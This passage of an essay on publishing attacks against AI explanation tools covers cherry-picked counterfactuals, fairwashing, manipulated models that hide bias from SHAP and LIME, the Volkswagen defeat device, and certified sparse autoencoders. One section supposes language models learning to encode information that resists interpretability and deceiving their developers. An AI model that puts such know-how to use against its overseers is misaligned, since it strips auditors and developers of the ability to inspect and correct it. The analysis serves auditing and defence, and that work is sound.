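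The distance is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, after rescaling income and age so that each runs from 0 to 1 across the available explanations. A change of gender or job type counts as 1. The distance is √(0.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.044 for A and √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.025 for B. A is therefore the better explanation if the criterion is changing the fewest features, and B is better if it is staying closest to the applicant's real data. Both criteria are common, so a lender can look at the results, report B and say that it always uses distance. An auditor can then reproduce B perfectly without learning that the lender picked the criterion after seeing the results.

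Hinns and colleagues also ran the test on real census data, with a provider who avoided any explanation that involved sex, marital status or family relationship. The provider claimed to choose explanations that changed the fewest features. The auditor, who had the provider's full code, found that every explanation reported for the first ten people was consistent with that claim. After checking 100 people, the auditor found eight cases in which an explanation that changed fewer features had been available. When the provider instead claimed to choose explanations closest to the person's real data, checking ten people was enough to expose the deception, so how much an auditor can detect depends heavily on what the provider claims.

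Average quality was of little use to the auditor for detecting cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each covering 500 people. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other avoided the sensitive ones. In 25 of the pairs, the run that avoided them changed fewer features on average, so it looked better by that measure. Chance variation between runs was often larger than the effect of the cherry-picking.

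### What this does to the value of secrecy

If many dishonest providers can already mislead auditors by choosing, secrecy about a fooling method protects fewer people. The worked example had 100 dishonest providers, and 60% of auditors relied on the tool alone. Suppose that 60 of these providers can get a flattering explanation by choosing one, and that publication raises knowledge of the fooling method among the other 40 from 5% to 20%. If auditors ignore the warning, the number they fail to catch changes as follows:

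Before: (60 + 40 × 0.05) × 0.60 = 37.2

After: (60 + 40 × 0.20) × 0.60 = 40.8

Publication adds 3.6 deceptions, compared with 9 in the original example. A warning that makes auditors run other tests also does more good, because those tests can expose chosen explanations as well as forged ones. Deliberate deception now declines once reliance falls below about 55%, rather than 15%. The 60 is invented, and the result assumes that auditors who read about one fooling method become warier of explanations generally.

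A provider can choose the explanation only if the provider supplies it. If a regulator selects the tool and its settings in advance and runs it on a bank's model, the bank can't choose the explanation. It would then need something like the method of Slack and colleagues, which can fool a tool that someone else runs. The same is true of feature visualization when the auditor produces the images. Keeping fooling methods secret is therefore more useful when audits are careful than when they are careless. Even in a careful audit, a bank may have cruder options, such as delaying access or handing over faulty data.

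### Why an absence of known cases says little

The research literature does not seem to document any company using a fooling method on a real auditor. The deceivers in it are researchers testing an idea or characters in an example. Goethals and colleagues describe hypothetical scenarios, and Hinns and colleagues' loan applicants are fictional. However, if anyone has been caught, the evidence is more likely to be in a regulator's files, a court record or a newspaper than in an academic paper.

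Even a thorough search that found no cases would be weak evidence that deception is rare, since a deceived auditor has nothing to report. The strength of the evidence depends on how often deceivers are exposed. Suppose 50 companies use such methods and each has a 1% chance of exposure. The chance that no case is known is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If only one company uses them, the chance is 99%. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should still give the first a probability of about 38% after finding no case. But if each company had a 10% chance of exposure, 50 deceivers would almost certainly produce at least one known case, so finding none would be strong evidence that deception is rare.

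The chance of exposure is probably closer to the low figure. Hinns and colleagues' auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten explanations despite having the full code. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also describes a result that detecting fairwashing is NP-hard under certain mathematical assumptions, so no efficient method is likely to catch it in every case.

Deception may also be rare only because few examiners demand explanations yet, in which case it could grow as more of them do.

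### Papers, code and who gains from them

Someone who reads about a fooling method still needs equipment and practical skill to build it, which Price's book called "tools and fingers." Released code removes much of that work, so more companies can use the method than the few that could build it from the paper alone.

Released code also saves defenders work. An examiner's office with one programmer can use it to check whether its own procedure would catch the attack. Researchers can usually run the code unchanged on the same public data sets, while a lender using it to deceive has to adapt it to its own model and customers without visibly reducing performance. Released code is therefore probably somewhat more convenient for defenders than for deceivers.

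Some researchers release a countermeasure with the attack. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025), a paper about providers who manipulate the data they give to auditors, came with code for the manipulations and for statistical tests to detect them. An auditor with little expertise can use the tests right away, but a deceiver can also run them in private before submitting any data.

Released code therefore most helps the fairly narrow group of deceivers who control their own model, could not have built the method themselves, and face an auditor too strict to be fooled by a conveniently chosen explanation. If that group is small, withholding code prevents little deception, but a single large lender in the group could affect many applicants.

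### AI agents that do research

AI agents can now read papers, write code and run experiments, which makes it easier to discover a fooling method independently. The task seems to suit them, because a program can check whether an explanation has changed while the model's decisions have stayed the same. A lender with no researchers may soon be able to buy work that used to require a specialist team. In software, independent groups using language models already report the same flaws within weeks of one another. No similar figures seem to exist for interpretability tools, so the size of the effect there is a guess.

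If deceivers can easily find a method themselves, withholding a paper about it delays them less and still leaves auditors unwarned. Auditors can also use AI agents to look for weaknesses in a tool before they rely on it. Whether a paper is published with its code matters less too, since agents can often write the code from a description.

This argument has limits. AI scans of the same software often report different flaws from one run to the next, so even if an agent could find a weakness, a particular deceiver's agent may not. A provider who asks a commercial agent to help deceive a regulator may be refused, and the request leaves a record with the company that runs the agent. Agents also find weaknesses partly by drawing on the many attacks that researchers have published. They may quickly find another variation on the attack against SHAP, but a researcher who discovers a new kind of weakness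 has less reason to assume that an agent would soon have found it.

### Models that learn from published work

Published papers can also end up in the training data of later AI models. Barez and colleagues warn that if interpretability methods and findings are in use or available online, sufficiently capable models may learn to encode information in ways that resist analysis. They say this could lead to an arms race with no clear end, in which better tools give models an incentive to become harder to inspect. In that case, the model itself would be the deceiver, and it might deceive its own developer.

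Barez and colleagues present this as a possibility but report no experiment that shows it. A model that has learned facts about an interpretability tool can't necessarily control its own internal activity well enough to use them. Training would probably have to reward changes in that activity in some way. Such training might produce the changes even if the model had never encountered a paper on the subject, in which case withholding publications would not prevent them.

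The concern also applies to papers that explain how a tool works, since they could help a model avoid it. Anyone who thought this risk was reason enough to withhold a paper would have to withhold much of interpretability research. Barez and colleagues, who oppose such restrictions, argue that openness lets independent researchers check and repeat one another's work and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

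A model that can rearrange its own computations in response to a paper may also be able to work out the tool's weakness without one. Publication would then make the most difference for models that can apply such knowledge but not discover it, much as it does for companies. Developers can leave certain papers out of a model's training data, whereas nobody can stop a dishonest bank from reading them. Excluding everything those papers say would be hard, though, because other people summarize, quote and discuss papers all over the internet.

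## Why a checking tool should not assume good intent

Dishonest providers may obtain fooling methods even if researchers don't publish them, so examiners have to decide which tools to trust either way. Geirhos and colleagues hold that a tool's reliability should not depend on assuming good intentions. More precisely, a tool used to check a party must give a correct result, or indicate that it cannot, even when that party tries to fool it.

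Let P(f) be the true answer to a question about a model f, such as whether it uses race, and let T(f) be the tool's answer. The principle requires that

T(f) = P(f) or T(f) = "cannot tell", for every f in S

where S contains every model that the provider could submit under the threat model. The words "for every" make this much stricter than an ordinary accuracy figure, which is an average over the models that researchers happened to test. In an audit, the provider chooses f and may look for one on which the tool fails.

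How strict the principle is depends on S. If the provider bought a finished model and cannot alter it, the tool has much less to withstand. A tool that always returned "cannot tell" would also satisfy the formula, so a useful one must give a definite answer often enough when the provider is honest. Auditors can't treat "cannot tell" as a pass, because that would give providers a reason to build models that no tool can interpret.

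Some providers would gain from a false result, and the provider trains the model and often runs the tool. The auditor cannot observe which providers intend to deceive. A result that is valid only when the provider is honest cannot show that the provider is honest, so an auditor who relies on it assumes part of what the audit was supposed to find out. Auditors can sometimes learn about intentions from other sources, such as internal emails or a former employee, but then they are trusting that evidence, which they could have done without the tool.

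### The lazy developer

A developer can mislead a checking tool without a sinister motive. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019), Heo, Joo and Moon imagine a developer whose income-prediction model turns out to be biased. Removing the bias would take work, so the developer changes the model to hide the bias in its explanation and submits it to a regulator. This developer never set out to discriminate and may just be trying to meet a deadline.

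Heo and colleagues showed that a model can be manipulated to fool an attribution tool. They trained a model on US census data, and the tool gave high importance to race and sex. After they manipulated the model, the tool no longer showed this bias, although the model's accuracy was essentially the same. They also manipulated three well-known image classifiers, which lost only about 2 percentage points of top-1 accuracy.

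Running a second tool might have exposed some of these manipulations. In one image classifier, a manipulation aimed at one attribution tool succeeded on 87.5% of 10,000 images. It also fooled a second tool on 66.8% of them, but fooled a third on only 0.8%. But an auditor would not know in advance which tools the developer had prepared for.

The regulator could detect the bias by ignoring the explanation and comparing the model's predictions for people who differ in race or sex. Heo and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they conclude that the regulator can't detect it without the original model or the training data, which the owner typically doesn't disclose.

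### Cooperative and adversarial contexts

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, recommend against assuming good intent. They call a context cooperative if the people giving and receiving an explanation share interests, and adversarial if their interests conflict. A company that builds a system for detecting skin cancer wants to give doctors the most helpful explanations possible. A bank that has refused someone a loan would rather give an explanation that the applicant cannot contest.

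According to Bordt and colleagues, much of the machine-learning literature implicitly assumes a cooperative setting, while lawyers mostly discuss adversarial ones. Developers can therefore come to trust a tool for debugging their own models, and regulators can then adopt it to check other people's.

They identify four choices that let a provider shape an explanation without attacking any tool:

- **The algorithm**, because tools often disagree, as the counterfactual tools in Goethals and colleagues' credit example did.
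- **The settings**, such as how much weight LIME gives to altered copies far from the original. Counterfactual tools also leave a choice among results. In a German credit data set, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person.
- **The decision boundary**, which separates the cases a model accepts from those it rejects. Two models of diabetes agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain them differently even for a patient about whom they agreed.
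- **The reference data set**, meaning the people with whom a tool such as SHAP compares the applicant.

The choice of comparison group can make a feature disappear from the explanation. Suppose a model deducts 20 points from every woman's score, and half of all applicants are women. Compared with all applicants, a woman's gender gets a SHAP value of −10. Compared only with other women, it gets 0, because her gender doesn't distinguish her from anyone in the group. Each value is correct for its comparison group, and a bank might have a respectable reason for choosing either one.

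A complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, so even an examiner with the source code and training data can check only whether the bank ran SHAP properly, not whether its explanation is the correct one.

Bordt and colleagues also point out that an examiner has to query the model even to check whether the explanations relate to it. An examiner who can do that may as well test the model's decisions for discrimination directly. These tests may resemble SHAP or LIME, but the examiner must design and run them. The provider then controls only the decision boundary, which the methods of Slack and colleagues and of Heo and colleagues manipulate.

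Bordt and colleagues' argument concerns explanations of single decisions based on tables of personal data. It applies less easily to tools for examining a large language model's internals, because developers often use these to learn about behavior that is hard to elicit with queries. They leave open how much an examiner can establish by queries alone.

### What a clean result is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much concealment reduces the value of a clean result. Suppose 20% of the models that come up for audit are biased. When nobody interferes, the tool clears 95% of fair models and 10% of biased ones. Out of 1,000 models, it then clears 760 of the 800 fair ones and 20 of the 200 biased ones. The chance that a cleared model is biased is

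20 / (20 + 760) ≈ 2.6%

so the test has reduced the auditor's uncertainty a great deal. Now suppose that some of the providers with biased models conceal the bias perfectly:

| Share of biased providers who conceal | Fair models cleared | Biased models cleared | Chance of bias after a clean result | Chance of bias after an adverse result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 760 | 20 | 2.6% | 82% |
| Half | 760 | 110 | 12.6% | 69% |
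| All | 760 | 200 | 20.8% | 0% |

If every provider of a biased model conceals the bias, the tool flags none of the biased models but still wrongly flags 5% of the fair ones, so only providers of fair models get into trouble. A clean result is also slightly worse than no test. The auditor already knew that 20% of models were biased, and a model that passes has about a 21% chance of being biased.

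The auditor sees the same clean report in every row, so cannot tell from it which row applies. The report is also not evidence against deception. In the middle row, 100 of the 1,000 providers (10%) are concealing a bias, and all 100 are among the 870 with clean results, so a clean result slightly raises the probability that a provider is deceiving the auditor, to 11.5%.

A cruder test may therefore be better if providers can't influence it. Suppose it passes 90% of fair models and 30% of biased ones, whatever the provider does. A model that passes then always has a 60/(60 + 720), or 7.7%, chance of being biased. This is three times as high as with the first tool when providers are honest, but lower than with the first tool once more than about 24% of the providers of biased models conceal the bias. An auditor who has no idea how common concealment is has a good reason to prefer the cruder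 test.

### "The enemy knows the system"

Cryptographers have worked with a similar principle since 1883, when Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* set out requirements for military ciphers. One requirement, as Tel Aviv University's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* translates it, is that the method must not need secrecy and should cause no problems if the enemy obtains it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put it more briefly as "The enemy knows the system."

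The sender and receiver still keep the key secret. The method is the general procedure for scrambling a message, and the key is a value that determines how the procedure scrambles a particular message. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* explains that cipher systems inevitably reach the enemy through mistakes, espionage, capture or reverse engineering. Replacing a method that thousands of soldiers use is slow and expensive, but they can change a key every day.

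The method behind SHAP is public, so an auditor who always runs it with the standard settings has no secret equivalent to a cipher's key. Test cases drawn at random after the provider hands over the model can serve as that secret, but they protect less than a good cipher does because a provider can still prepare for a whole type of test. For example, if every test case is an invented applicant, a model that recognizes invented applicants will pass whichever ones the auditor picks.

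Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy knows the method. The principle does not require them to publish it, so someone could accept it and still want to withhold a particular fooling method for a while. But they could not defend a checking tool by arguing that few people know how to fool it.

### The test that Volkswagen recognized

Volkswagen's diesel cars are probably the best-known case of a product that behaved well only during its test. US regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published sequence of speeds. In its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that its software recognized these sequences. The car met the limits for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, during a test, but on the road the software made the emissions controls much less effective. According to the US Environmental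 Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 had such software, and their emissions were up to 40 times the standard.

Laboratory tests correctly measured the emissions of Volkswagen's cars in the laboratory, but regulators wrongly assumed that the cars would behave the same way elsewhere. LIME and SHAP similarly rely on a model treating invented applicants like real ones. The official notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the position of the steering wheel among the software's inputs. That input could help the software detect a test, because nobody steers a car while it is being tested on rollers.

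The regulators' routine checks also missed the problem. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a note for the US Congress, explains that manufacturers retest their own cars after production and that the agency tests a few dozen more each year. Neither program found anything wrong. The European system relied more on government testing before sale, and it failed too. Independent testing is therefore not enough if the manufacturer can recognize the test.

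Researchers at West Virginia University revealed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. Two of the three cars they tested were Volkswagens with the software, which emitted up to about 40 times the limit. The researchers didn't need to suspect fraud or know how the software worked, and their report did not accuse Volkswagen of wrongdoing, according to the Qatar Tribune. Their method worked because it measured the emissions regulators cared about, under conditions that did not trigger the software to reduce them.

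Volkswagen's response to regulators shows how hard it is to observe intent. *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (U.S. Department of Justice) describes employees giving regulators innocent-sounding technical explanations for about a year and a half. In *How Volkswagen Fooled Regulators Around the World* (Kim and Kerley, 2015), a spokesman for California's air regulator says the company blamed "this or that" in meeting after meeting, while the regulator's own laboratory kept finding the same result. Inside the company, a manager wrote to a colleague, "It should first be decided whether we are honest," a line the Qatar Tribune quotes from the criminal complaint against the manager. Regulators might have heard much the same explanations from a company that had decided to be honest.

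The environmental agency then changed its testing. In *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, a letter to manufacturers, Bunker (2015) announced that the agency might test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably expect in normal use, in addition to the standard tests. An official told reporters that the agency would not reveal the new tests. "They don't need to know," he said, according to Good Morning America.

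This fits Kerckhoffs's principle fairly well, though it may look like the secrecy he warned against. The rule that cars must be clean in normal driving is public, and only the particular test is secret. That test can serve as a key if the agency keeps changing it. If the agency ran the same test every year, a single leak would let manufacturers prepare for it.

The comparison with AI is limited because nitrogen oxides are a physical quantity that a road test can measure, while no instrument can measure the true reason a loan model refused one applicant in the same way. The closest equivalent is the model's record of real decisions, which can show that similar applicants of different races got different answers.

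### False results that nobody intended

An auditor needs this principle even when the provider is honest, though people often describe it as a rule about dishonest ones. Some false results come from carelessness, as when a developer leaves a tool on unsuitable settings. Tools also fail on networks that nobody has manipulated, as happened in tests of feature visualization. Such errors can make a network look better or worse than it is.

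An incentive pushes the errors in one direction even if everyone involved is sincere. Suppose a team builds ten versions of a loan model, all of them biased, and submits the first one that the tool clears. Each version has a 10% chance of passing. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If every team works this way, nearly all the fair models pass too. Out of 1,000 models, about 130 biased and 800 fair ones would get clean results, so a model with a clean result would have a 14% chance of being biased. That is slightly higher than when half the biased providers concealed on purpose. The real figure would probably be lower because the ten versions would resemble one another. Still, this can happen without anyone on these teams thinking of the repeated attempts as cheating.

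Noppel and Wressnegger worried that developers could accidentally train models to give false explanations. If a developer trains a model to give race a low rank in its explanations, training rewards any change that lowers the rank, and the model may more easily learn to hide its use of race than to stop using it. An AI company that inspects its own models could unintentionally fool itself in the same way by training a model until its interpretability tools report nothing bad.

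Motive matters for deciding whom to punish, but an auditor deciding whether to believe a clean result can largely ignore it. US emissions law takes a similar approach. Under the definition in the plea agreement, which doesn't refer to the engineers' intent, a device counts as a defeat device if it makes emissions controls less effective in normal driving and none of a few exceptions applies, such as protecting the engine from damage.

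### Most uses are cooperative

One objection is that few people who use interpretability tools face an opponent. Bordt and colleagues agree. They limit their criticism to adversarial contexts and expect explanations to remain useful for debugging and scientific discovery. The principle that a tool should not assume good intent applies only when the tool is used to check someone, so a researcher exploring a network can still use a tool that a hostile provider could fool.

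An explanation produced during cooperation can later be used in a dispute. A hospital and the maker of its diagnostic system may cooperate for years, until a patient is harmed and sues them both. The maker may then use explanations it produced to help the doctors as evidence in its own defense. Whoever asks for an explanation should therefore consider who might later rely on it.

Even if nearly all providers are honest, a clean result may be no reason to trust a model more. Suppose only 1% of models are biased, and every provider with a biased model conceals the bias. The chance of bias after a clean result is then about 1.05%. That is low, but it was 1% before the test, so the auditor's confidence comes entirely from believing that biased models are rare.

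Reputation can keep a provider honest. Bordt and colleagues note that people have a reason to give correct explanations when they expect to deal with the same person again and a false explanation would damage that person's trust. A bank deals with its supervisor repeatedly, but it may never see a rejected applicant again. Even with the supervisor, reputation keeps the bank honest only if false explanations are eventually discovered.

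### Would the principle discard useful tools?

Few existing tools could meet the principle of not assuming good intent against a provider who controls the whole model, and there are limits to what any tool can guarantee. If auditors gave up every tool that someone can fool, they might have very few left.

A checking tool does not have to assume good intent, because its adverse results may be informative even when its clean results cannot be trusted. When half the biased providers concealed their bias, an adverse result raised the chance of bias from 20% to 69%. An auditor can therefore act on adverse results and record clean ones as "cannot tell". This stops working as concealment becomes nearly universal, because almost all adverse results then fall on honest providers.

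The US environmental agency kept its laboratory tests and added others that were harder to recognize. The laboratory tests still measure emissions under controlled conditions, which makes cars easy to compare, and they can catch manufacturers who exceed the limits without trying to hide it.

Tolerating a weak test also puts honest providers at a disadvantage. According to Yacobucci, the West Virginia measurements indicated that a BMW diesel could meet the emissions targets. A manufacturer that spends money to meet a standard has to compete with one that only appears to meet it. A bank that spent months removing a bias from its model would face the same problem.

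### Penalties and whistleblowers

A provider who fears a large fine may not risk deceiving auditors, and an employee may report the deception. In the example, if penalties reduced the rate of concealment among biased providers from 50% to 10%, the chance of bias after a clean result would fall from 12.6% to 4.8% without any improvement in the tool.

The U.S. Department of Justice lists $4.3 billion in penalties against Volkswagen, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion. Together these come to about $34,000 for each car. But a company deciding whether to cheat will also consider its chance of getting caught. If that chance is 1%, the expected cost is only about $340 a car. The same fine deters more when detection is better, so penalties depend partly on the tests they are supposed to replace.

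Car emissions cases give limited support to the idea that penalties can replace checks that do not assume good intent. Yacobucci reports that the Environmental Protection Agency has repeatedly found defeat devices since the 1970s. Honda and Ford settled such cases in 1998 for $267 million and $7.8 million, and Volkswagen had already been accused in 1973. Penalties may still have deterred other manufacturers, but a list of cases would not show this.

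Many people at Volkswagen could have reported the software. Digital Trends, citing a report on the company's internal investigation, says virtually everyone in the diesel group knew of the illegal activity. Volkswagen admitted in the plea agreement that engineers objected in 2006, and that a supervisor decided to continue and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. Some employees raised concerns again when the company made the software better at recognizing a test, and a supervisor approved the change in April 2013.

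Regulators did not hear the truth from a Volkswagen employee until August 2015, after more than a year of testing the cars and asking questions. By then, they had also threatened not to certify the 2016 models, according to the indictment reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *Text of the Second Superseding Indictment charging six VW executives and employees* (2017). The employee spoke against management's instructions. The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen's Diesel Whistleblower Identified in New Book* (2017) reports that a California official later confirmed who it was. The employee explained the reason for the discrepancy, which road tests could not do, but regulators had started asking questions because of a test that Volkswagen's software failed to recognize.

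Speaking up can also put a worker's job at risk. Fortune (2016) reports that another Volkswagen worker sued the company, alleging that it fired him after he tried to stop it from deleting evidence. Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to obstructing justice by destroying documents.

Whistleblowers may be rarer in AI than in the car industry. Volkswagen's deception involved engineers, supervisors and an outside company over nearly ten years, but the lazy developer could alter a model alone and tell nobody. If training produces a misleading explanation by accident, no one at the company knows there is anything to report.

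## How far tools can be made to withstand deception

A published warning does more good if someone can repair the tool. The repairs to LIME and SHAP worked against the tested attack, but a provider who has read about a repair may find a way around it. A stronger repair would come with a proof that no deception of a stated kind can succeed. In September 2026, two researchers published the first such guarantees for tools that examine the inside of large language models.

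### Proving that a stand-in matches the model

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested two kinds of networks that stand in for part of a language model. Sparse autoencoders reproduce the model's internal activity at one point, while transcoders reproduce what one block of the model computes. Both produce a short list of labeled features, and an auditor who reads that list has to assume that the stand-in matches the model.

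Ladner and Althoff's example is a request about culturing a sample with laboratory equipment. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, four of the eight most active features for the word "culture" had labels about biology. They then searched the range of internal states around harmless rewordings, such as "somebody" for "someone", and found a state in which none of those four features was in the top eight. An auditor who blocks requests based on such features might stop the original and let the altered one through.

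To measure how much an explanation changes, they compared the 20 most active features before and after. The Jaccard index divides the number of features that two lists share by the number of different features on both lists together:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two lists of 20 features share 10, they contain 30 different features between them, so J is 10/30, or about 0.33. The table gives the overlap in each model's worst layer for four of the nine stand-ins, with the approximate number of shared features in brackets.

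| Model and stand-in | One word replaced with a synonym | Whole sentence reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.27 (9 of 20) | 0.05 (2 of 20) |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 (16 of 20) | 0.38 (11 of 20) |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.62 (15 of 20) | 0.33 (10 of 20) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, sparse autoencoder | 0.37 (11 of 20) | 0.12 (4 of 20) |

GPT-2's sparse autoencoder did worst of all nine, and the paper's most striking figures, drops of 73% and 95% in overlap, come from it.

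These overlaps are also pessimistic. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff ran the paraphrases through the model, recorded the range of every internal number, and formed a box containing every combination of values within those ranges. If one paraphrase raises the first number and another raises the second, the box includes a state in which both are high, even if no real sentence produces it. But a proof about the whole box also covers every paraphrase inside it, so nobody has to test each one.

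A high overlap is not enough, because a stand-in that always showed the same harmless features would score a perfect 1. The stand-in also has to stay close to the model, which Ladner and Althoff define as δ-equivalence. For a sparse autoencoder S, it requires that

|hᵢ − S(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ, for every state h in the box and every number hᵢ in that state

GPT-2 uses 768 numbers to describe each piece of text at each layer. If δ is 1, the stand-in is off by at most 1 in each of them. For a transcoder, the same limit applies to the difference between its output and that of the block it replaces.

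Finding the smallest δ exactly is usually infeasible, but two methods can bound it. A search for bad cases gives a lower limit by finding an error that actually occurs. A verification program gives an upper limit by computing a region that is certain to contain every possible error. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, which means that the stand-ins do get worse there and the verifier isn't just overestimating the error.

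Ladner and Althoff then retrained the sparse autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer. Ordinary training rewards how closely a stand-in matches the model on the original sentences. Verification-aware training also penalizes the size of the region of possible errors, computed for the whole box. This reduced the certified limit on the error by about 90%. The average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, which makes the explanation shorter, but the stand-in became slightly less accurate on the original sentences.

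### What the certificate leaves open

Despite the 90% reduction, the certified limit after retraining was still about 50 for the median test sentence and above 870 for a quarter of them. For half of the test sentences, by contrast, the box extended at most about 0.7 from its center in either direction in any of the 768 numbers. The certificate therefore still allows errors many times larger than the differences between paraphrases.

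The features remained fragile too. The verifier could guarantee only 2 or 3 of a sentence's 20 most active features a place in the top 20 throughout the box, though the others might also stay there. Ladner and Althoff attribute this largely to the language model, which changes its prediction of the next word for 21% of the minor paraphrases. If a model treats two wordings differently, an accurate stand-in ought to show different features. The prediction stayed the same for the other 79%, although a model's internal activity can change a lot without changing its top prediction.

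The proofs also cover only one layer at a time. To certify the whole model, the verifier would have to show that every output from one layer's box falls inside the next layer's box, and the boxes are still too small for that. GPT-2, released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, far fewer than the models whose safety people now debate. Even a stand-in that matches the model perfectly might have no feature for a dangerous idea, so an auditor would never see it.

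The deceiver in this threat model rewords an input. A provider who builds the stand-in and writes its labels could deceive in other ways, such as giving a harmful feature a harmless label. The certificate doesn't rule this out because it covers only numbers, not whether the labels are accurate.

Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that their findings could help someone produce misleading interpretations, but they consider publication clearly beneficial because the same findings let practitioners certify when they can trust an interpretation. Their argument is stronger than it would be if the paper only warned of the weakness, because the paper also includes a way to measure and reduce it. But most of the benefit is still to come, since nobody can yet certify a whole language model this way. The added risk is probably small, because earlier work had already shown that small changes to a text can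 disturb sparse autoencoders.

### Attributions that cannot answer the question

Better training cannot remove some failures of interpretability tools. Geirhos and colleagues proved this for feature visualization, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved something similar for tools that score input features.

Their theorem covers attribution tools that are complete and linear, including SHAP. A tool is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and the model's average output. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect.

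Suppose, for example, that a lender's model uses only income and gives an applicant 60 points, while the average is 50. Completeness requires income's score to equal the difference, +10. But the score is +10 whether earning slightly more would raise the applicant's result, lower it or leave it unchanged. An applicant who takes +10 to mean that earning more would help may be wrong.

With more features, the tool has more numbers to report, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that the ambiguity remains. They imagine someone using the scores to test whether a model has some property near a particular input, such as responding to a feature. Sensitivity is the chance that the test flags a model with the property, and specificity is the chance that it clears a model without it. If both have to hold for every possible model, then

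specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a test is guaranteed to be right 80% of the time when a model should be flagged, it can therefore be guaranteed to be right only 20% of the time when a model should be cleared. Flagging 80% of cases at random, without examining the model, would do equally well.

The theorem assumes that the tool compares the input with at least some data further away, and that the model could be any function in a rich class that includes piecewise linear functions. Neural networks meet the second condition. The theorem does not apply if the user knows that the model is linear, because SHAP then gives the right answer.

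Worst cases can be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard data sets. They tested whether the tools could be used to tell if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments, although nobody had manipulated the networks. LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, did much better on some tabular data sets but no better than chance on images.

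They recommend a more direct method, which is to change the feature and see what the model does. Suppose the output never changes faster than a known rate L. To find out whether it responds by at least ε when a feature varies over a range δ (here a range, not the error limit above), an auditor tries n random values. The guaranteed chance of detecting a response is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has at least a 40% chance of revealing the response, so five queries have about a 92% chance. The test produces no false positives. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and ten features require roughly 20,000 queries for a 90% chance.

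This method requires the auditor to know L, but a dishonest provider could build a model whose output changes more abruptly than the provider admits. It also requires the model to answer the auditor's queries as it answers real applicants, which the disguised models of Slack and colleagues did not do.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a related conclusion by asking what an explanation rules out. They count an explanation as informative only if it leaves the reader with a less complex set of possible models. SHAP explanations are not informative about decision trees in general, but they are if the reader knows that the tree is shallow. A developer could therefore make explanations informative by disclosing that the model is simple or robust, or by guaranteeing that an explanation holds for a whole neighborhood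 of similar inputs. An auditor who distrusts the developer would also have to check these claims.

However, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for some extremely simple functions in which one group of features is correlated. Scoring the features as a group solves that particular problem.

### Detecting a misleading explanation

If auditors can't prevent false explanations, they might still detect them. In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues studied a company that explains its complicated model with a simpler one, such as a short decision tree. They proved that if the complicated model is unfair, some fairwashing is unavoidable, even when the company is honest.

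Suppose a bank approves 60% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 20 points. An honest simple model repeats 90% of the bank's approvals and mistakenly approves 10% of the people the bank rejected, at the same rates for both sexes. It approves 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of men and 42% of women. The gap has shrunk to 16 points because random errors pull the two groups together. In general, the part of the gap that disappears is

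gap × (1 + F − T)

where T is the share of approvals that the simple model repeats and F is the share of rejections that it turns into approvals. Here that is 20 × (1 + 0.1 − 0.9) = 4 points. The impossibility therefore depends on the simple model being an imperfect copy. If it matched every decision, T would be 1, F would be 0, and nothing would disappear.

A dishonest bank can close the gap completely by placing the errors where they help:

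| Invented example | Honest simple model | Fairwashed simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's approvals repeated, men / women | 90% / 90% | 80% / 95% |
| Bank's rejections turned into approvals, men / women | 10% / 10% | 5% / 20% |
| Total approved, men / women | 58% / 42% | 50% / 50% |
| Agreement with the bank's decisions | 90% | 86% |

An auditor who looked only at agreement would see little difference. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues propose a detector, FRAUD-Detect, that instead compares the two groups' error rates and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a threshold.

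They also tested it against a company that knows how the detector works, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. One model of criminal defendants had a gap of 21.4 points. With the threshold at 0.2, the company could hide the whole gap without being flagged. At 0.1, it could hide at most half, leaving a gap of 10.7 points. A lower threshold would limit deception further but would eventually flag honest companies, because their simple models also make somewhat uneven errors.

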